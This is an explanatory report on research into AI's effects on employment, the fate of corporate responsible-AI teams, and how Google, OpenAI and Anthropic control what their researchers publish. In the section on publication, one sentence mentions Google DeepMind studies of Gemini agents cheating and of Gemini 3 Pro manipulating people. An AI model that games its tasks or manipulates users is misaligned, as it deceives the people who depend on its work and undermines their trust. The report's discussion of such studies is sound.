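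Anthropic's latest report, from June 2026, puts computer and mathematical work at roughly 30% of the Claude use it sampled, compared with about 4% of US employment (Anthropic, 2026). The drop since the first report doesn't show that people use Claude less for programming. The first report covered only Claude.ai chats, sampled over a short period. Since then, much of the programming has moved to Claude Code, and Anthropic has added Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, and begun sampling conversations every day. Newer users also bring tasks from lower-paid jobs. The two published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from each change.

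The June report also classifies what Claude produces. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of outputs in chat and Cowork. This does not show a further fall from 30%, because the figure counts outputs rather than tasks and excludes Claude Code.

The figures for automation also depend on the product. In September 2025, Anthropic labelled 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. The trade publication PPC Land reported that augmentation on Claude.ai had reached 53% by February 2026, up one point in three months. Automation among business customers fell sharply in the same period, and PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified. The figures for Claude.ai have stayed close to half, so they don't show a clear trend towards handing work to AI.

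People may be handing over more work by switching products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. On Anthropic's 1-to-5 autonomy scale, Claude averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work, and the rest came from the different mix of work.

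Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. Their optimism may be justified, but people who already liked AI may also delegate more. The respondents were regular Claude users and only 12% were women, so their answers are a poor guide to what workers in general expect.

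### What might happen by 2030?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that calculates growth, wages and unemployment from assumptions about AI. In the model, the economy consists of a huge number of tasks, each done by a worker or by capital such as computers, whichever is cheaper. The model assumes that AI directly affects the tasks of workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up about 62% of American workers, but not those of other workers, such as builders and electricians.

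The main inputs are how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it saves each time, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks appear for people to do. The researchers chose three sets of values for 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
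| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

A short formula gives the approximate gain in productivity:

gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

In this formula, 0.6 is the share of income that goes to workers, *m* is the share of tasks AI can affect, *d* is how often people use AI for those tasks, and *a* is the saving, measured as a logarithm. A saving of 36% makes *a* equal to 0.45. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than this because automation also attracts investment in capital such as data centres.

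In the extreme scenario, AI performs 7.5 times as many tasks as in the modest one, but people lose about 27 times as many. In the modest scenario, AI performs 4% of tasks (20% of 20%) and replaces the worker in half of those. New tasks make up for half of that loss, so people lose about 1% of their tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of tasks, replaces the worker in 90% of those, and creates no new ones, so people lose 27%.

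Without AI, the model economy grows by 2% a year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the substantial scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by about 4%. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, but employment in cognitive occupations falls by more than 20%, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts overall unemployment in that scenario at nearly 12%.

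In the extreme scenario, where growth is very fast, cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34% more. This happens because different kinds of work depend on each other. For example, if AI makes it cheaper to design buildings, customers will want more of them, and more bricklayers will be needed to build them.

Unemployment rises in the model because a laid-off software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, and because pay in cognitive jobs falls slowly. If pay fell at once, employers would keep more of these workers. The researchers also assume that switching to the other group of occupations is harder in the more extreme scenarios. So part of the rise in unemployment comes from assumptions about the job market, not from what AI can do.

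Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out rapid progress in robotics, financial crises, and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less, causing other people to lose their jobs. They also leave out most of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Partly for that reason, faster research adds well under 1% to workers' productivity by 2030 in the scenarios. They describe this figure as probably a lower bound.

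Some of the model's inputs come from the other kinds of evidence. OpenAI's exposure ratings guided the assumption about how many tasks AI could affect by 2030, and Claude usage data provided the starting point for 2026. The lowest value for how often AI replaces workers is similar to the automation share in the Economic Index, but the two studies define automation differently. In the model, it means that a machine does the task and the worker is no longer needed for it. The Index counts Marta telling Claude to fix her website as automation even if she would never have paid a programmer to do it.

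### Do Anthropic's staff expect more than the public?

The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults for their own assumptions. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the public's answers with those of Anthropic's staff. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 1,334 employees answered in August 2026, and gives the growth rates in the last row:

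| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could do 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Median GDP growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The staff's median is higher than the growth rate in the extreme scenario. The staff may know more about what is coming, since they work with the newest models every day. But people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many of the staff do the kind of work AI is best at.

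In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree about how capable and useful AI will be, and much less about how that would affect jobs.

### Hiring inside Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Junior positions fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%.

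The number of junior employees may have grown even as their share fell, because Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If the technical staff grew from 100 people to 300 while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors would double from 21 to 42. A growing company may also want experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having nobody free to train beginners.

The managers' answers are more direct evidence of AI's effect on hiring. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. They can be wrong about their reasons, particularly at a company that expects AI to replace a lot of work, but they know which positions they decided not to fill.

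By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were logging six hours for every hour employees worked. Another Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond, so the hours don't mean they did six times as much work. Employees spent 22% of their own time managing agents, up from 10%. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can do.

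The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code after they started using agents, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code people wrote. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the engineers did not adopt agents at random. If some began using agents just as they started a large project, they would have written more code anyway.

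Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. It may be one for other software companies, but it's a poor guide to most employers. Anthropic makes the tools it is studying, employs the people who know best how to use them, and can change a model that doesn't suit its work. It was also growing extremely fast, so it could slow junior hiring without laying anyone off. A hospital or a building firm has none of these advantages, and much less of its work is text and code.

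Anthropic also benefits if customers believe that its agents can replace labour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. This commercial interest is a reason to want outsiders to check the records, but it doesn't show that the hiring figures are wrong.

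Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews about 58 other businesses that use Claude. By their accounts, these businesses had laid off few people but were hiring less, and they often gained the most from AI when they redesigned jobs to suit it. Because these businesses had all chosen to buy Claude, the interviews can't show how common reduced hiring is among employers in general.

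### What have independent researchers found?

Independent studies can follow many more employers. Stanford researchers found that employment of young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to others (Fortune, 2025). In their 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs 19% below that of their peers.

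The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has dropped more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had greatly reduced hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), young people in Canada were also finding it harder to get jobs with little exposure to AI. If hiring falls in both kinds of job, something other than AI is probably causing at least part of the decline.

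The findings of Anthropic's March 2026 study of the national labour market are also tentative. TechInformed reports that young people's hiring into occupations exposed to AI was 14% lower than in 2022, but that the result was barely statistically significant. Some of those who weren't hired into these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. In July, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far, according to Fortune (2026). A month earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

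Amodei was talking about the future, so both statements can be true. Almost all the differences between the economic scenarios appear after 2027, so a quiet labour market in 2026 fits both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one.

The company studies and the French and American research both suggest that AI may first affect who gets hired, but the sizes they report differ widely. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell by two-thirds, whereas the Stanford gap is 19%. These figures measure different things, but using Anthropic's to predict the effect on young workers elsewhere would probably exaggerate it.

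### Did AI cause the losses?

Suppose an accounting firm that usually hires ten trainees hires only five this year. An exposure study can show that AI could speed up bookkeeping. A test like GDPval can show that a model prepares accounts as well as an accountant does, and the Economic Index can show that people use Claude for accounting. A projection can give the number of accountants who would lose work if firms replaced them at a certain rate. None of these methods covers the firm's decision or what it would have done without AI, so they can't show whether it hired fewer trainees because of AI or for another reason, such as losing a large client.

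The independent studies come closer to an answer by comparing occupations exposed to AI with others. If employment falls among young accountants and programmers but not among young nurses, a general recession is a less likely cause. But the occupations differ in other ways. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Programmers would probably have had a harder time finding work after that even without chatbots.

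Job losses in one occupation can also come with gains in another. If Marta fixes her own website, a programmer might lose a small job, but Marta might use the savings to hire an assistant at the bakery. The Economic Index would record only the conversation about the website.

A stronger study would follow similar firms that began using AI at different times and compare their hiring before and after. Researchers would need AI companies' records of when each customer started and how much it uses their products, along with payroll records from governments. Because firms choose when to adopt AI, which could bias the comparison, researchers would ideally persuade some companies to give it to randomly chosen offices first.

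## How long do responsible-AI and societal-impact teams last?

Research on AI's effects on hiring or loneliness can take years, so it depends on companies continuing to employ the people who do it, and their record is poor. Meta closed two responsible-AI teams, which were supposed to find and reduce the harm its products do, after about four years each. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Companies usually reassigned most of the staff, so it is hard to tell how much of the work stopped. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has survived and is now part of a larger institute, but it had only nine members in late 2025.

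### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Five cuts at large technology companies attracted most of the attention:

| Team | Founded | Peak size | What happened | Where staff went | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | 2018 | About 24 | Closed in September 2022 | Mostly other Meta teams | Teams for specific issues are a better use of resources |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | By 2021 | Unclear | All but one person laid off in November 2022 | Out of the company | Twitter was losing money |
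| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | By 2020 | About 30 | Cut to about 7 in October 2022, closed in March 2023 | Mostly other Microsoft teams; the last 7 or so lost their jobs | Product teams should do more of the work |
| Twitch (owned by Amazon), ethical AI | Unclear | Unclear | Cut in March 2023 | Unclear | No public explanation |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 | Unclear | Moved in June 2022, split up in November 2023 | Mostly generative-AI products | Staff would keep supporting responsible AI |

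Meta's Responsible Innovation team worked with academics, users and privacy specialists to find ethical problems in new products. In 2021, Margaret Stewart, the vice president who founded it, published a blog post explaining why she was optimistic about its work. Meta closed the team a year later, according to Taylor's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022). Most members were to move to other roles, but Meta did not guarantee everyone a job.

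Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* reports that Meta gave no reason for dissolving the team. Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”* (2022) adds that the spokesperson thought teams working on specific issues would use the money better. This is a partial reason, but it doesn't explain what had gone wrong with the old arrangement.

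Twitter's team had published evidence that the company's image-cropping software favoured white faces. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half the staff within days, including nearly all of this team. In March 2023, the Financial Times reported the cut at Twitch and said every team working on AI products there would be responsible for addressing bias. The best-known dispute of the period, over the dismissals at Google's Ethical AI team, was about what researchers could publish.

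These cases don't show how long such teams usually last, because teams that carry on rarely make the news. The five cuts were at four companies, which is 8% of the companies with responsible-AI teams if there were 50, but half if there were only eight. Averaging the lifespans of the closed teams would also be misleading, since it leaves out every team that is still going. Four of the five cuts came between September 2022 and March 2023, when technology companies were laying off all kinds of staff.

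### Microsoft: what moved and what stopped?

Microsoft's case is the best documented, because Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* draws on a recording of a staff meeting. In October 2022, Microsoft cut the Ethics and Society team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He refused an employee's request to reconsider.

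Montgomery also said that the team was evolving, not going away, and that more of the work would happen inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and principles. It also said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for putting those principles into practice, both in that office and in product teams. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on AI risks. The reply is accurate but incomplete, because those three groups did not necessarily do the closed team's work.

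The office continued to write principles. The Ethics and Society team helped designers apply them. It created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. It also wrote rules for areas that had none. One former employee said people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied to their work.

Team members who moved to product teams could have kept helping designers in this way, depending on what their new managers asked of them. Someone who still spends one day a week looking for possible harms would count as transferred, but so would someone who now only designs menus and does none of the old job. Platformer does not report what the transferred staff did next.

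Microsoft's clearest loss was a group that could examine work across products without belonging to any one product team. Someone on the Bing team who thinks a feature should be delayed has to tell the manager who would miss a deadline as a result. A separate team can raise the problem with less risk to its members' careers, although the end of this team suggests the protection is limited.

Microsoft didn't have to follow the team's advice while the team existed, and it didn't always do so. In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Its researchers warned that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching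 the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns.

Meta made a stronger promise than Microsoft when it closed its Responsible Innovation team. APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* reports that most members were to keep doing similar work elsewhere in the company. If they did, much of the team's work continued. But this was Meta's forecast at the time of the closure, and checking it would require asking the same people a year later.

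### OpenAI's short-lived teams

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for increasingly powerful AI. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. According to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024), Brundage thought his research would have more impact outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and had done what he set out to do there. He also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI.

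Quartz reports that the team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the other members went to various teams. The economic work continued, since OpenAI's economists published *How People Use ChatGPT* the following year. It is harder to say what happened to the advice on readiness, because much of it was probably private and a lack of publications would not show that it had stopped.

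A month before the closure, OpenAI had created another team with a broad social purpose, called Mission Alignment and led by the safety researcher Joshua Achiam. It was supposed to promote the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix describes its job as explaining that mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, and checking that internal operations were consistent with the mission. In early 2026, OpenAI closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

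Achiam became "chief futurist", whose job was to study how AI would change society. 凤凰网's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the appointment to February 11 and his last working day to July 24. A team of seven had become a job for one person, who stayed less than six months. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) reports that Achiam gave no specific reason for leaving but suggested that he could now pursue the same mission outside a leading AI company.

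OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. He was to overlap briefly with Achiam, and his job includes working with OpenAI's researchers and policy staff. If the new team studies the same questions, OpenAI will have continued the work under a third name, but each change of name and leader makes it harder to finish a study that takes several years.

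What counts as a closure was again in question in the summer of 2026, this time for OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks rather than everyday effects on society. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

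The two accounts agree that separate people now handle separate risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives a fair argument for that arrangement. A central team's warnings can get filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers can get problems fixed. But it may be unclear who has the authority to stop a release. In early August, OpenAI slowed down its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical level, so somebody there could still act on a bad result. The company has not said who made that decision.

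Most societal research has no such trigger. If OpenAI stopped studying loneliness among its users, that wouldn't make a model miss a threshold or delay a release, and outsiders might notice only that a follow-up study never appeared.

### Why do companies close these teams?

General layoffs are the simplest explanation, and they probably account for most of what happened at Twitter. They also help explain the closure of Responsible Innovation at Meta, which came after the company's first fall in revenue since going public, in a year when its shares had lost more than half their value. They explain the Microsoft and OpenAI cases less well. Microsoft announced its 10,000 layoffs in January 2023, three months after it had cut the team to about seven people, and Montgomery had given speed as the reason for that earlier cut. OpenAI was growing quickly when it closed AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

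The sums also suggest that salaries were not Microsoft's main concern. If each of the last seven employees cost $300,000 a year, closing the team saved about $2 million a year. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. If a warning from the team delayed a product and reduced Microsoft's share by a tenth of a point, the company would lose $200 million a year, about a hundred times what the team cost. Salaries may still have been part of the reason, because large layoffs consist of many small savings.

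The conflict between caution and fast launches is better supported than the other explanations, because Montgomery, a Microsoft executive, described the pressure to the people affected. He described something closer to competition for staff, in which a company in a hurry wants its engineers and designers working on the product, than to punishment for obstructing a product. Team members also said they generally tried to support product development.

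Companies that break up a central team usually cite its weak ties to their products. Meta (2022) made this argument when it broke up its central AI organisation that June, saying that centralisation had some advantages but made it hard to integrate the organisation's work into products as deeply as it wanted. Meta gave ownership of its AI systems to the product groups and moved Responsible AI to a team called Social Impact. Separating Responsible AI from the groups that controlled the systems could have made it even harder for its staff to integrate their work into products.

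A team's place in the company may matter less than this argument implies. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team closed even though, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, it was already part of a group that built AI services. Whether anyone else in the company uses the team's results may matter more. At OpenAI, the part of AGI Readiness that stayed together was economic research. A company can use that research to understand its customers and answer politicians' questions about jobs, but it has a much harder time using advice that it isn't ready for AGI.

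Some teams seem to depend on one person. AGI Readiness closed when Brundage left, and Meta's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, left as the company broke up his organisation. But a leader may also leave because support for the team is already fading. Stewart's example also shows that a vice president's public enthusiasm does little to protect a team. Support from whoever sets the budget probably matters most, and outsiders rarely learn about it until it ends.

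### Anthropic's team and the new institutes

In late 2025, a profile in The Verge reported that Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. beSpacific's excerpt of the profile, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, says the team had no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, wants it to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons to hide, and to share them with both the public and Anthropic's leaders.

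That aim would have worried a manager in Montgomery's position, but Anthropic has kept the team for at least three years. The team was already publishing in 2023, when Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude for discrimination. It has lasted nearly as long as Meta's teams did, though Anthropic has not yet shrunk in that time.

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic put the Societal Impacts team into the new Anthropic Institute together with Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, as Ekpotu (2026) reports in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The merger doesn't appear to be a quiet way of closing the team. Anthropic said that it was expanding all three teams, and Societal Impacts has kept its own name and page. The number of posts listed under it rose from 25 in November 2026 to 30 in December, though some of the added posts may be older ones moved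 from other categories, since the number under Alignment fell by one.

The Institute also has a powerful sponsor in Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who became the company's Head of Public Benefit when he took charge of the Institute. A co-founder is harder to overrule than a vice president, which should make the teams safer while Clark is there and interested. But three teams now depend on the same person. Anthropic might reduce that risk by giving the Institute a budget fixed for several years, but it mentioned no such commitment when it announced the Institute.

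The announcement also didn't give a number of staff. It named three founding hires, including the economist Anton Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia and may go back. It also said the Institute was looking for a small group of analysts to connect its research and present it to the public. Without a headcount, outsiders can't tell whether the research staff is growing as fast as the company. Anthropic has roughly tripled in size in a year, so Societal Impacts would need about 27 people to keep the share of staff it had in late 2025.

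The DeepMind Institute, which opened on September 16, 2026, has a similar name but is a different kind of organisation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is the institute's managing editor and leads it with Demis Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. In their opening essay, quoted by Curi, the three write that the researchers involved "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds as evidence comes in.

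The DeepMind Institute has a managing editor and is closer to a magazine than to a research team. Of the five pieces on its site at the launch, one was the introduction and another was an essay by Hassabis that had already appeared on X. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who wrote about monitoring the reasoning of AI models, already worked on safety at Google DeepMind. Google could keep such a site going for years with a few editors, and the site might look the same whether Google doubled or halved the number of people it pays to study AI and society.

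## Who controls what company researchers publish?

A company that pays for research usually decides whether the public sees it. Some review is reasonable, for example to protect trade secrets and users' private data. But researchers at Google and OpenAI have accused the companies of holding back or softening unwelcome findings, and some have left over it. Anthropic's researchers say they are free to publish embarrassing results, and they have published some. However, that freedom seems to depend on the goodwill of the company's leaders, not on a rule that outsiders can check.

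### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team of 12 at Google that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru was working with several Google colleagues and some outsiders, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on a paper about the risks of large language models. They called it *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* because they thought such models put likely words together without understanding them, somewhat as a parrot does.

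MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft's four main warnings. Training large models used a lot of electricity. The training text was too large to check properly for racist and sexist language. The money spent on these models could have paid for research on smaller models or on ones that might understand language. Finally, people could easily mistake fluent text for accurate text. In 2017, for example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

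The draft drew mostly on other people's research and had 128 references. But one of the models it discussed, BERT, was part of Google's search engine, the company's main source of income.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. In November, her manager's manager called a meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper by the 27th. The reasons were in a confidential document. Her manager could read it to her, but nobody would tell her who had written it. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, adds that Google offered the alternative of taking its employees' names off the paper.

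Gebru said she would leave after a transition period unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and its treatment of her. On December 2, she announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but it ended her employment immediately instead of after the transition period she had proposed, and gave the email as a reason.

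Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. They had then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, the reviewers found that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

The complaint about the deadline may be fair, since telling the public relations staff about a planned paper isn't the same as giving reviewers a finished one. The complaint about missing research is a weak reason to withdraw a paper. The draft already mentioned some of that research, Bender was willing to add more, and the conference would do its own review. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.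 Taking Google's employees off the paper would have separated Google from the argument without fixing any of the faults Dean described.

Mitchell criticised Google publicly and used software to search emails for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. The company said she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Many employers would object to that, so this case is less clearly about publication than Gebru's. But the search for evidence grew out of the dispute over the paper, and after Mitchell's firing the team had lost both its leaders in less than three months.

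*Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Google had just put its AI ethics teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* reports that the company had also told staff it would change its research and diversity policies.

The dispute hurt Google's researchers much more than it hurt the paper, which was still published. Tech Brew (2021) notes that a computer science conference had accepted it, and that searches for "large language models" had jumped the week after Gebru left. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the four published authors as Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious play on Mitchell's name.

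### A more positive tone

Google had begun tightening its rules months before this dispute. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes a new "sensitive topics" review, which three employees said began in June 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on any of dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. This review was in addition to the usual check for trade secrets.

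The reporters, Dave and Dastin, found three papers that had changed after comments from Google's reviewers or managers:

| Subject | In the draft | In the published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | They can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization | They can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content |
| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | Softer wording, though the authors still wrote that they had fixed inaccurate translations |
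| Models that repeat their training data | This could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | No mention of the legal risks |

A senior manager had told the first paper's researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The researchers removed every reference to Google's products. Readers of the published version would learn what a good recommendation system might do, but much less about what YouTube's might be doing.

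The third case is less one-sided because Google let its researchers publish the finding that a language model could reproduce people's personal data and a page of a Harry Potter book. But the company's review, which took more than 100 emails, removed the part that would have been most useful to someone who wanted to sue.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Dean had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. That shows Google allowed a lot of research on the subject, but not how many of them changed in review. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the new process.

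Google DeepMind also tightened its rules, seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they couldn't imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

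Hiding a product's faults is much harder to defend than keeping a new technique from competitors, which is ordinary commercial secrecy. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, some researchers alleged that the company had also held back work showing that its own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

If so, the restriction was incomplete. In 2026, Google DeepMind published its studies of cheating among Gemini agents and of manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, both of which are unflattering to a product Google sells.

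### Research or advocacy at OpenAI?

The complaints at OpenAI are about economic research. Tom Cunningham, who helped write the study of how people use ChatGPT, left the company in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a WIRED report on his departure. In a farewell message, Cunningham wrote that the economics team was caught between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left. Anonymous sources said the company had become more reluctant to publish on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40–60 minutes a day.

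OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024. That expansion doesn't show that OpenAI published unwelcome findings, since a company can do more research and still choose which results to release.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave a different answer in a message to staff. He argued that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that it also has to take responsibility for what happens because it builds the technology. This could mean the company should fix the problems it finds as well as describe them. It could also become a reason to delay a paper until the company has a solution to announce with it.

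The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Google, because the complaints describe a general drift, while in Google's case reporters saw drafts and internal messages about particular papers. The OpenAI complaints fit an earlier remark by Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team and said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him.

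OpenAI published GDPval, its test of professional work, even though one of Anthropic's Claude models did best. The result weakened OpenAI's sales pitch but supported the claim that AI is useful at work, so publishing it doesn't show whether OpenAI would publish a study that found large job losses.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI for different reasons from those behind these departures. She had worked there for two years, on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026, as ChatGPT began to show advertisements, and explained why in a New York Times essay. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she worried that selling advertising based on what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs could lead to manipulation. She did not object to advertising in itself,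 since running models is expensive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about advertising.

By March, Hitzig was one of the first people hired for the Anthropic Institute. Her move suggests she had more confidence in Anthropic's plans than in OpenAI's. But the reasons she gave for leaving OpenAI were about a product, so they are weak evidence of which company gives researchers more freedom to publish.

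### Is Anthropic different?

Deep Ganguli promised that Anthropic's Societal Impacts team would publish "inconvenient truths," according to a December 2025 profile in The Verge. In the profile, he says that leadership had always supported the team. He had persuaded two researchers to join instead of going to graduate school, though they worried that a university would give them more freedom to publish findings that made AI companies look bad. He told them that, in his experience, the team could publish such findings even when they exposed something Anthropic needed to fix.

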